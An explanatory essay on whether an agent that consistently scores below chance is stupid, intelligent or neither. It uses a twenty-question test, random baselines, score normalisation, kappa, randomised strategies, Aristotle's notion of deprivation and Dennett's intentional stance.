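# Is an agent that reliably fails its goals stupid, intelligent or neither?

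## What is being judged when an agent is called stupid or intelligent?

Psychologists and computer scientists mostly define intelligence by what it achieves. An intelligent person, animal or machine reaches its goals in both new and familiar situations, and a stupid one misses them. This definition works well enough for agents that do moderately or well, but it is awkward for an agent that misses its goal so regularly that it would have done better by guessing blindly. Such an agent may simply lack ability, but it may also have no goal, hold a false belief about what it has to do, or be skilfully pursuing something else. The case interests philosophers and researchers in agent foundations (the field that studies what agents, goals and beliefs are in general) because it shows a difference between how well an agent does and how able it is, which people don't usually distinguish in ordinary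 talk.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards. An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every possible history of observations. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, which represents how far the agent has met some *goal*. These definitions don't require an agent to have a mind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, allow an agent to be an algorithm that prints the digits of a number, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

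*Capability* concerns what an agent could achieve if it aimed to, whatever it actually aims at. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a thing just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and the proposal depends mostly on what "tried" means. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing artificial systems for awareness, explains that "reliably" excludes isolated successes and those that come from memorising the answers or gaming the test.

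Legg and Hutter illustrate the terms with a small game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise, and then another round begins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds on average, while either of the other guesses wins a quarter.

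When a player bets on how many heads two coins will show, the winnings depend on the player's ability, the environment, luck and the player's goal. A player who can keep count will notice if the coins are biased and change the guess. Always guessing one head is the best policy for fair coins, but it wins nothing if both coins are two-headed. Even with fair coins, that policy loses half the rounds on average. A player who wants to lose will guess none or two instead, and will still win a quarter of the rounds on average. Inferring any one of these four factors from the winnings therefore requires some knowledge of the other three.

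### A test of twenty questions

Suppose a teacher gives five candidates a test of twenty true/false questions, with one point for each answer that matches the key. Ten of the statements are true and ten are false. In the terms above, the printed questions are the observations, the pencil marks are the actions, the teacher with his key is the environment, and the stated goal is to get as many points as possible.

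The coin-flipper tosses a coin for every question. She is a *random agent*, one that chooses each available action with equal probability whatever it observes. Her expected score is 10, though she may well get 8 or 13 on a given day. The next candidate writes "true" twenty times and gets exactly 10. If fourteen of the statements had been true, this candidate would have got 14 without knowing any more. The expert knows the subject and gets 20. The reverser knows it just as well, but works out the right answer to each question, writes down the other one and gets 0. The last candidate is a rock, and its answer sheet stays blank.

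A teacher who only counts points gives both the reverser and the rock 0, although the reverser gave twenty wrong answers and the rock gave none. He also gives about the same mark to the coin-flipper and the candidate who always writes "true", although the coin-flipper gets about half of the true statements and half of the false ones right, while the other candidate gets every true statement right and every false one wrong. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) develops a statistical method for drawing such distinctions by comparing a subject's pattern of results with the demands of each task. The paper finds that systems with similar overall scores can differ a great deal in capability and bias.

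The reverser is the difficult case. People have defended, or could defend, three verdicts on him, each based on a different idea of what intelligence is.

### Stupid, because performance is what counts

On this view intelligence is success, or the power to produce it, and the reverser has produced none. Legg and Hutter drew on ten well-known definitions of human intelligence, most of them from psychologists, to propose that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and memory, not as any particular set of them. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on language models, counts a capability as present when a model's average score stays significantly above a baseline, even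 when the wording changes slightly. By that definition, with points as the score and the coin-flipper's 10 as the baseline, the reverser lacks the capability to answer the teacher's questions.

There are also practical reasons to judge by answers. A teacher cannot inspect knowledge directly, and an employer who needs correct answers will get none from the reverser. If teachers gave marks for ability that never shows on paper, any weak candidate could claim to have failed on purpose.

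However, performance on one occasion is a poor guide to intelligence, as Legg and Hutter's own example shows. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player answers "Yes", the questioner hands over the note; if "No", he pockets it. He then points to the next note and asks again. An intelligent player may try both answers a few times, but will settle on "Yes" well before the thirteenth note. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "Yes" in the thirteenth round, so the sensible answer is fatal. A very dim player, who has not noticed the connection between the answers and the money, may happen to say "No" in that round and survive by what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck".

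Nobody would call the survivor the more intelligent player. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent chooses the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, whether or not they succeed this time, so their formal measure adds up expected rewards over a vast range of environments. A third player who had been told about the gun would also say "No" in the thirteenth round, so the same answer, with the same outcome, can come from ignorance or knowledge.

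Failures on single questions are just as ambiguous. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls one failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since a language model can fail because of ambiguous wording, a random slip or a fault in the program that reads its answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether such models have minds, says that one may still credit a system with an ability if something else explains the failure better than a lack of that ability. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three chunks rather than as individual letters, in which case the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

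A defender of the performance view can accept all this and ask for averages over many trials. The reverser would still average 0, because he would get 0 every week. He is a *reliable failure*, an agent that consistently scores below a random agent on a stated goal over many trials. The performance view would call him stupid, but his consistency is also the main evidence that he is intelligent.

### Intelligent, because the answers carry full information

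A coin-flipper would get all twenty answers wrong less than once in a million sittings, and bad reasoning does not readily produce that result either. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time, and argues that faulty reasoning is not wrong reliably enough for one to find the truth by simply negating its conclusions. The reverser's answers are wrong that reliably, so a teacher who discovers what he has done can swap every "true" and "false" to get a perfect copy of the key. The same swap would not help the coin-flipper, who would still expect 10 points, or the candidate who always wrote "true", who would still score 10, and it cannot be applied to the rock's sheet, which has no answers.

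Those who call the reverser intelligent take intelligence to be competence, which cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish from performance. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows itself on an occasion. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), contrast a student who cheats, and so performs well without competence, with a knowledgeable student who panics and performs badly. The reverser has the knowledge, like the student who panics, but unlike her he could hand in a perfect paper if he wanted to, so he has the capability by Harding and Sharadin's test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also allows for his case, since it separates absent capabilities, which need training, from latent ones, which need only the right prompt, and for him that might be a large enough bribe.

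If the reverser wanted a 0, he also did what he set out to do. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines successful intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", a definition that Legg and Hutter include among their ten. By that definition, getting the 0 he wanted would show intelligence.

All this assumes that a very able person can have a very odd aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls it the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and leaves open whether some goals are irrational in a richer sense.

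So a critic may call it perverse to want a 0, but that is no ground for calling the reverser stupid. Bostrom admits exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. The second exception resembles the reverser's case but does not cover it. He wants a low mark, and he needs his knowledge to get one. If he forgot the subject, his marks would rise towards 10.

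*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that an absolute separation of intelligence and values is unrealistic, because organisms learn what they need in order to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. This may well be right about how minds come to exist, and it gives a reason to expect few creatures whose main goal is to fail. It is a much weaker objection to the verdict on the reverser, who could have learned his subject for ordinary reasons and only recently decided to get everything wrong. That verdict requires only the modest version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that there is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals.

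The claim to know what the reverser wanted is the weaker part of the case. A sixth candidate might know as much as the expert and want full marks, but misread the instructions and think that "true" is the mark for a false statement. Her answer sheet would be identical to the reverser's. Something similar happens in real testing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the child who fails a false-belief test, which checks whether children understand that other people can be mistaken, because she does not follow the wording of the question. The teacher can be fairly confident that both candidates needed knowledge to produce their sheets, but he cannot tell from the sheets that the reverser got the result he most wanted and the sixth candidate got the one she least wanted.

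### Neither, until someone fixes a goal

One can also reject the question as incomplete. If intelligence is a relation between behaviour and a goal, we have to name the goal before we can ask whether an agent is intelligent. Legg and Hutter come close to this view. They grant that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They also cite the psychologist James Drever, for whom intelligence begins where an individual is aware, "however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". The answer can depend heavily on which goal is chosen. Legg and Hutter joke, when discussing animal testing, that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

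The goal the teacher printed at the top of the paper determines how many points each candidate gets, but not whether the candidate adopted that goal, which is in doubt with the reverser. If the goal is to get points, the expert is the best of the five and the reverser has failed completely, and their positions are swapped if the goal is to get none.

But the rock, whose sheet is blank, also has no points, so it has met the second goal as fully as the reverser did. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case of the same difficulty, a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, so that every policy is optimal, even doing nothing. The teacher can exclude the rock by making the goal harder, for instance by requiring a wrong answer to every question. Then only someone who knows the subject can expect to meet it. Fixing a goal makes the question meaningful, but a score reveals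 ability only if an agent without ability would probably miss the goal.

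## What does a random agent's score tell us?

The coin-flipper's expected score on the twenty-question true/false test is easy to work out. It is 10 points, so a score of 10 is no evidence of knowledge. If each question had four options, a candidate who guessed blindly would expect 5 points and would reach 10 or more only about once in seventy sittings, so a score of 10 would be fairly good evidence of knowledge.

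To interpret a raw score, we need a *baseline*, the score of a simple reference policy on the same task. The usual reference is the random agent, whose expected score on a test is the *chance level*. Researchers similarly use randomly chosen portfolios to judge investors. The baseline shows how much an agent can score without any ability. That amount depends on how we assume an agent without ability would act, and several assumptions are reasonable.

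### Building the baseline into the score

Researchers who compare agents across many tasks often put the baseline into the score itself:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

The reference is usually a skilled human. Suppose a random agent averages 200 points in a game and a human averages 1,200. An agent that averages 700 gets (700 − 200) / (1,200 − 200) = 0.5, because its average is halfway between the random agent's and the human's. An agent that averages 100 does worse than the random agent and gets −0.1.

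Other ways of rescaling don't give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models learn unfamiliar games, divides each score by a reference score for the game without first subtracting a random agent's score. With the numbers above and the human's score as the reference, the random agent would get 17% and the worse agent 8%. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), another set of games for language models, sets its zero at the lowest reward in the recorded trials. With either method, an agent that does worse than chance looks to a reader like any other weak agent.

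The best-known use of the random baseline comes from Atari video games. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues reported their program's results on a scale where a random agent scored 0 and a human scored 1 (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). Researchers still use the 2015 reference scores, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints them for 26 games. The random agent averaged 227.8 points in Alien and 10,780.5 in Crazy Climber, while the human averaged 7,127.7 and 35,829.4. A raw score of 5,000 therefore converts to 0.69 in Alien and −0.23 in Crazy Climber.

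The same list shows why we should be careful when comparing negative scores. In Pong the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the worst possible result is −21. The random agent averaged −20.7, so an agent that lost every point would do only slightly worse than chance, with a normalised score of about −0.01. An agent that scored nothing in Crazy Climber would get a normalised score of −0.43. The difference comes from the games, not from how badly or skilfully either agent played.

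Examiners have an older device, the *correction for guessing*:

corrected score = right − wrong / (options − 1)

On a question with four options, a blind guesser is wrong three times for each time she is right, so taking off a third of a point per wrong answer cancels what she gains by luck. A candidate who knows 8 of 20 answers and guesses the other 12 can expect to get 3 of those right and 9 wrong, for a score of 11 − 9/3 = 8. On the true/false paper, each wrong answer loses a full point. The expert still scores 20, the coin-flipper averages 0, and the candidate who always wrote "true" gets exactly 0. The rock also gets 0, because it has no wrong answers, and the reverser gets −20. The teacher can now tell the reverser from the rock, but can no longer tell the rock from a typical guesser.

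The correction treats every wrong answer as a failed guess. A candidate who knows 8 answers on the four-option paper and is firmly mistaken about the other 12 gets 8 − 12/3 = 4, half the number she knows. The correction also assumes that each option is correct equally often. If fourteen of twenty statements are true, the candidate who always writes "true" still gets 14 − 6 = 8.

*Cohen's kappa* deals with the second problem. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same items into categories:

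kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the candidate and the key would agree if each kept the same proportions of "true" and "false" but assigned them to the items at random. On the paper with fourteen true statements, the candidate who always writes "true" agrees with the key 70% of the time, and the expected agreement is also 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7, so kappa is 0. The reverser never agrees with the key. He writes "true" six times and "false" fourteen times, which gives an expected agreement of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 and a kappa of −0.42/0.58, or about −0.72. On the original paper, with ten statements of each kind, his kappa would be −1, even though he knows the same amount in both cases.

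### Which agent counts as ignorant?

The correction for guessing and kappa give different results for the candidate who always writes "true" because the correction compares her with a guesser who favours no option, while kappa compares her with one who shares her habits. A card experiment shows how much can depend on the choice of guesser. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Lawful Uncertainty*, takes it from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who credits it to Amos Tversky. Subjects predicted, one card at a time, whether the next card would be red or blue. Seventy per cent of the cards were blue, and the order was random.

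A subject who tosses a coin for each card is right 50% of the time. One who says "blue" for 70% of the cards and "red" for the rest, to match the frequencies, is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. One who always says "blue" is right 70% of the time, and no strategy can do better on average because the order is random. Most subjects came close to matching the frequencies. Even those who earned a nickel for each correct prediction, over a thousand trials, said "blue" only 76% of the time. If their guesses were unrelated to the order of the cards, they were right about 60% of the time and earned around $30, compared with the $35 they would have earned by always saying "blue".

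Whether these subjects did well depends on the baseline. They scored ten percentage points higher than the coin-tosser and almost ten lower than a subject who always says "blue". All three have a kappa of 0, because none of them can tell one card from another. But the subject who always says "blue" knows which colour is more common, and acting on that knowledge raises their raw score but not their kappa.

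Here are the expected numbers of correct answers for several simple policies on the two versions of the teacher's test and on a run of 100 cards:

| Policy | Test, 10 true and 10 false | Test, 14 true and 6 false | 100 cards, 70 blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Constant, rarer answer | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Constant, majority answer | 10 | 14 | 70 |
| Matching the frequencies | 10 | 11.6 | 58 |
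| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chance looks like a single number in the first column only because the answer key is evenly split. In the second column, a candidate with 13 points beats the coin-flipper but loses to someone who knows only that most of the statements are true and so answers "true" every time. Always giving the majority answer is a stricter baseline, but it requires knowing which answer is in the majority.

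Doing nothing comes last in all three columns, but in other tasks it does better than acting at random. To judge whether an AI system has done harm, Marklund and colleagues compare its results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that presses buttons at random would hardly change anything, so it would do slightly worse than no agent. In an environment where random actions are likely to change everything, the random agent could wreck what people have built. They reject the random baseline as a measure of harm because it can be harmless or disastrous depending on the environment. In a room full of vases, a robot that stands still and a rock would score equally well against the no-deployment baseline.

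A random agent's score depends on how it chooses at random and how it is scored. Suppose a player may pass or name one of 99 prices. If it draws evenly from all 100 actions, it passes once in a hundred turns on average. If it first picks the type of action and then the price, it passes half the time. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, uses the two-step method. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) rates language models in games with hidden information by how much of the gap they close between a floor agent and an ideal reasoner. On its measure of how rational each decision is, the random player's distance in the game Liar's Dice is 0.557 if the scorers use the full set of probabilities behind each move, and 0.30 if they use only the move the player made.

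In games against opponents, "chance" is also ambiguous. Three equally good players should each win about a third of their matches, and one might call that chance. A player who picks legal moves at random usually does far worse. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a random player who faced two language models at each of ten board games averaged 0.8% on the arena's score. A player with fixed rules of thumb averaged 10.0%, and one that searched ahead through possible moves averaged 44.6%. Random play is so weak in some games that beating it is little evidence of skill. In *RuleSmith* (2026), two fairly small language models won every match against a random player in a strategy game.

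### Tasks that reward anyone

A random agent can also score well, as every agent does in Legg and Hutter's environment of constant maximum reward. Real tests can have a milder form of this problem. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents with interactive behavioural experiments, and its developers also ran a script with no language model that presses a random valid key on every trial. Over ten sessions on each of ten tasks, the script had a mean composite score of 31.31. It earned full marks for completion, because it always reached the end, but only 0.159 on a component that depends largely on accuracy. In an earlier version of the benchmark, random key-pressing passed some behavioural checks too easily, so the developers tightened two of them, replaced one and dropped another. Without the script's published score, a reader might take a composite of 35 for a modest achievement, although it is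 less than four points above the random result.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to remove this problem by revising the universal measure of Legg and Hutter, who rank the random agent lowest among agents that aren't trying to do badly. Rewards in that measure are never negative, so even a random agent's total goes up the longer it plays, and a high total may come from good play or just from a long game. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also point out that the measure favours environments that are simple to describe, so ones with constant rewards are common, and the tester learns nothing from them.

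They therefore impose two conditions. At every point in an environment, at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards, so that the agent's choices always matter. The environment must also be *balanced*, which means that each reward lies between −1 and 1 and that a random agent's expected total is 0. This rules out benevolent and hostile environments, where acting at random would earn a positive or negative total on average.

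In their example, a robot faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball and one is empty. The robot gets two bananas for pressing the button at the white ball, one for the empty cell and none for the black ball, which the testers score as +1, 0 and −1. The balls appear in one of four arrangements with equal probability: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black and white-black-empty. A robot that always presses the first button finds the white ball half the time and never the black one, so it averages +1/2. A robot that always presses the second button, or always the third, finds the white ball a quarter of the time and the black ball half the time, so it averages −1/4. A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, the mean of the three buttons' averages.

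A robot that looks at the balls could get +1 every time. The robot that always presses the first button never looks at them, yet it scores halfway between the random agent and perfect play. Balancing an environment sets the random agent's score, but not the scores of other agents that ignore what they observe. Any single environment may reward some habit of acting without looking, so a tester needs many environments that reward different habits.

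Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found another gap when they turned to timed tests scored by average reward. An agent can act once at random and stop if the reward is positive. Otherwise, it keeps acting randomly, as fast as it can, until its average rises above zero, and then stops. It ends with a positive score in a balanced environment without having learned anything. Their remedy is to reduce the score gradually during long periods of inactivity, so that the score of an agent that stops for good returns to 0.

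### Can noise improve a system?

Replacing some of an agent's choices with coin tosses sometimes improves its performance. In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky argues that if adding noise improves a system, some step in it was doing worse than random. He also argues that anyone who knows enough to see this can use the same knowledge to build a better system without the noise.

His main example is a combination lock with four steps and twenty numbers to choose from at each step, which allows 160,000 combinations. A simple program enters 0-0-0-0, finds the lock still closed, and keeps entering 0-0-0-0 forever. A program that enters random combinations does better, opening the lock after 160,000 tries on average. A program that works through the combinations in order needs only about 80,000 tries on average, and never more than 160,000, because it doesn't repeat itself. The first program is stupid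 because the combination stays the same and 0-0-0-0 has already failed. If the combination changed at random every second, all three programs would be equally good.

Noise can also help by hiding a mistake. Yudkowsky imagines a learning program that has seen 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and predicts blue with a probability of 90%, because it reacts too strongly to each card. By the usual quadratic measure of error, that forecast is as bad as saying 50%. The programmer shuffles some random cards into the training data, half of them blue and half red, and the forecast drops to the correct 70%. The noise offsets the program's overreaction, but if the cards came in a pattern of seven blue and then three red, the program might now miss it. Making the program react less strongly to each card would correct the forecast without hiding the pattern.

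A reader called Nominull gave a short argument for the principle in a comment on the earlier essay. A random policy is a mixture of non-random policies, and its expected score is the weighted average of theirs. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so at least one policy in the mixture scores at least as well as the mixture. The three button-pressing robots, with +1/2, −1/4 and −1/4, are an example. The argument proves that a good non-random policy exists, but it doesn't show how to find one. Yudkowsky grants that using everything one knows can take more computation than it is worth, and that a random method that needs little computation may then be the sensible choice.

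The argument also assumes that the environment reacts only to what the agent does. An opponent who can predict the agent also reacts to its policy, and in rock-paper-scissors this changes the result. Suppose a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always chooses rock, or follows any other fixed sequence, will lose every round once the opponent works out the pattern. Playing randomly with uneven odds is better but still loses on average. If the player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who plays paper every round will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, gaining an average of 1/4 per round.

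A rock-paper-scissors player can be exploited unless they choose each move with equal probability. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that the player chooses rock, paper and scissors. The opponent's average gain is s − p from playing rock, r − s from playing paper and p − r from playing scissors. These gains add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can profit by playing that move. They are all zero only when r, p and s are each one third. Every opponent, however clever, averages 0 against that policy.

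Noise helps here, and no predictable policy does as well against such an opponent. Yudkowsky had allowed for this exception, and in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* he explains why he thinks his principle still holds. The random player wins only a third of the rounds, so it isn't playing cleverly. It does better than the alternatives because the opponent's intelligence is useless against it. Playing randomly also prevents it from exploiting a predictable opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it still averages 0, while a player who noticed the pattern would choose paper and win every round.

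The same essay discusses a mathematical result that seems to favour noise even where nobody is playing against the agent. A program receives predictions from n experts, follows the opinion with more total weight, and halves the weight of each expert who turns out wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the program makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A version that follows each opinion with a probability equal to its share of the weight makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average. With 16 experts and 10 mistakes by the best of them, the limits are about 34 and 19. This second version varies its choices much as the subjects did with the cards, but Yudkowsky attributes its advantage to the way the proof treats the worst case. The proof allows for an environment that picks cases to defeat the program and can predict what a fixed rule will choose, but not the random numbers. If the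 environment had a copy of those numbers, the lower limit would no longer hold. He predicts that on ordinary problems, with experts who do better than chance, the version without noise will make fewer mistakes.

*The Power of Noise*, a reply on the same forum, accepts the averaging argument but objects to treating the exceptions as rare. A rock-paper-scissors player can lose to anyone who is better at the game, not just a superhuman opponent, and can stop the losses by playing at random. The reply also gives cases without an opponent, such as medical or social experiments. Researchers who assign people to groups at random don't need to know everything else that might affect the outcome, and they often run the experiment because they know so little.

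The objection limits Yudkowsky's principle but doesn't overturn it. If the environment doesn't respond to how the agent makes its choices, a system that improves when noise is added has a correctable fault. If an opponent is trying to predict the agent, randomizing may be the best strategy available, and uniform random play is hard to beat. The ratings in *SocialGym* fit this. In games of hidden roles, the median language model is rated 205 points above the random player, which gives it an expected score of about 76% against that player under the standard Elo formula. In the simple matrix games, which include rock-paper-scissors, the median lead is 10 points, for an expected score of about 51%. Two models rate clearly below random in these games, by 97 and 68 points.

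In rock-paper-scissors, a model cannot lose on average to a player that picks its moves at random. It can still rate below the random player if others predict its moves and beat it, because the random player breaks even on average against everyone. A player will keep losing to an opponent who foresees its every move. Such a player reliably fails its goal, but it loses so regularly because of what the opponent knows.

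## Are random policies and inert objects stupid, or is the word out of place?

Aristotle distinguished between lacking something and being deprived of it. In chapter 10 of the *Categories*, he says that we call a creature blind or toothless only if it lacks sight or teeth at a time when it would naturally have them. A stone cannot see, but nobody calls it blind. "Stupid" seems to work the same way. It implies that intelligence is missing from something that could have had it.

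By this rule, the rock that left its true/false test blank has no intelligence but is not stupid. Aristotle mentions looser kinds of deprivation in *Metaphysics* V.22. A plant is in a sense deprived of eyes because other things have them, and a mole is deprived of sight because animals in general can see. We could call the rock stupid in the plant's sense, but the word would then apply equally to water and chairs, and would mean only that they don't think.

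With random agents, it matters whether we mean a person or a rule. The coin-flipper can read the questions and think about them, so she could be stupid. Whether she is depends on why she tossed the coin, since a candidate who knows nothing about the subject loses nothing by guessing. The rule "toss a coin for each answer" is not the kind of thing that understands questions. An electronic coin-tosser is more like the mole, because it is an agent in the formal sense and many such agents can learn, but no machine built to toss coins can.

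The reverser, who knew the right answer to every question and wrote the wrong one, is an adult who can read and reason, so "stupid" could be true of him, even if it turns out to be false. A baby who scribbled twenty wrong answers would be too young to be called stupid, just as it is too young to be called toothless.

### What people call stupid

Aristotle's rule fits how people use the word, at least among the students in one study. Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs (2015), in *What is stupid?*, collected stories in which someone had called an action stupid, or could have. They took 85 from blogs, news sites and forums, and 83 from university students who wrote down one such event a day for five days. They added 12 altered versions, changing either how responsible the person was or how serious the consequences were.

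The raters were 154 Hungarian undergraduates. Each questionnaire contained 15 stories, and between 26 and 31 students completed each version. They said whether they would call the action stupid, how stupid it was on a scale from 1 to 10, how responsible the person was, and which of 30 psychological factors had contributed. They agreed closely about which actions were stupid. After removing stories that few raters called stupid or whose causes they disagreed about, Aczel and colleagues sorted the remaining 154 into three groups by the causes the raters had chosen:

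| Group | Share of stories | Mean stupidity rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident ignorance | 49% | 8.49 | Burglars steal GPS devices, thinking they are phones, and leave them switched on |
| Absentmindedness or lack of practicality | 33% | 7.32 | Someone puts too much air in their car tyres |
| Lack of control | 18% | 8.03 | Someone cancels on a good friend to go on playing video games |

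None of these descriptions could fit a rock or a coin-tossing machine, because neither has confidence, attention or impulses. The candidate who reversed all her answers because she misread the instructions fits the second group well, although she knew as much as the expert. The reverser doesn't clearly fit any of the groups, since he was informed, attentive and in control. Raters might still call his decision stupid if he lost a university place because of the 0. In the six stories with altered consequences, raters called the action stupid about 56% of the time when the consequences were negligible and 80% of the time when they were serious.

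The raters also almost never called an action stupid if they thought the person bore no responsibility for it. Such cases made up 18 of about 3,300 "stupid" answers, or 0.5%, and Aczel and colleagues suggest that responsibility may be a precondition for the word. This would rule out calling rocks stupid, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters may seldom have seen a case where they thought the person bore no responsibility. Even in the stories rewritten to remove responsibility, its median rating was 6 out of 10. According to The Psychologist, the results also may not hold beyond a group of students in Hungary.

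The study is about actions, and a clever person can do something stupid. It also covers only humans, so it cannot settle what to say about machines. Aristotle's rule is hard to apply to machines too, because it depends on what a thing would naturally have, which is unclear for a chess program or a thermostat.

### Does it help to assume a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a test that applies to any kind of object. In what he calls the *physical stance*, we predict the object's behaviour from physical laws and what it is made of. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. The test is whether we can predict the behaviour better, or with less work, from the intentional stance than from the physical stance.

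*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A strong go program is easiest to predict by assuming that it wants to win, because a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

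They turn the test into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is something we describe directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an *agent* is something we describe by a goal it pursues, with some allowance for mistakes. If we consider both descriptions equally likely before seeing any behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

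Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, so a description that would fit almost any behaviour scores lower than one that made the observed behaviour likely in advance.

We can try this on the teacher's test, which has ten true and ten false statements. Suppose the agent explanation is that the candidate is guided by the answer key but makes mistakes at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each score from 0 to 20 then has a probability of 1 in 21. Only one answer sheet scores 20 and only one scores 0, so each of them has that full probability. But 184,756 sheets score 10 and share it equally, so each has a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. Suppose the device explanation is that the candidate ignores the questions and writes "true" at an unknown rate. The same arithmetic then applies to the number of times "true" appears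 on the sheet.

| Candidate | Probability of the sheet if an agent | Probability of the sheet if a device |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 in 21 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| Reverser | 1 in 21 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| Always "true" | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 21 |
| Coin-flipper with 10 right and 10 "true" | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 3.9 million |

The expert and the reverser both come out as agents, at odds of 184,756 to 1. The reverser gets the same odds as the expert because the range of error rates includes 100%, and a candidate who is always wrong is as predictable as one who is always right. We can't tell from the calculation whether the reverser wanted to score 0. The candidate who always writes "true" comes out as a device at the same odds. The rock is an even simpler case, since a device that never writes anything is certain to leave a blank sheet.

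The coin-flipper's answers show no goal or habit, and the two explanations fit them equally poorly. Plain coin-tossing gives every possible answer sheet a probability of about 1 in a million, which is almost four times the probability that either explanation gives hers.

Orseau and colleagues ran their own version on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An object moved up, down, left or right, and the program compared two explanations of its path. Either the object was an agent heading for one of the balloons, or it was a device reacting only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the program favoured the device explanation by a factor of more than 200 million. It favoured the agent explanation by a factor of about 940 when the object went straight to the magenta balloon.

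One object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The program still classed it as an agent, by a factor of almost 100,000, because the goal explained its path far better than simple reactions did. The program can therefore recognise an agent that pursues its goal badly, and we might reasonably call such an agent stupid.

The program gave a probability of 0.92 that the object that moved at random for 100 steps was a device. But it had to choose between two explanations, device and agent, and both fitted badly. If we give each direction a probability of one quarter at every step, the path is about 20 times more likely than under the device explanation and about 240 times more likely than under the agent explanation. The 0.92 therefore means only that the device explanation fitted less badly, not that anyone had found the mechanism behind the moves.

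The results also depend on which goals and devices the observer considers, which limits the calculation as a test of whether a thing is an agent. For example, an object trying to stay as far as possible from every balloon would have a goal that isn't on the list. Orseau and colleagues accept this limit, and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

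### Every behaviour maximises something

If any goal is allowed, every behaviour fits some goal perfectly. This objection comes from a debate about *coherence arguments*, arguments that an agent should act as if it assigned a number, or *utility*, to each outcome and chose whatever had the highest expected utility. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement, can trade an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and end up three pennies poorer. Some writers concluded that any sufficiently capable system would pursue goals.

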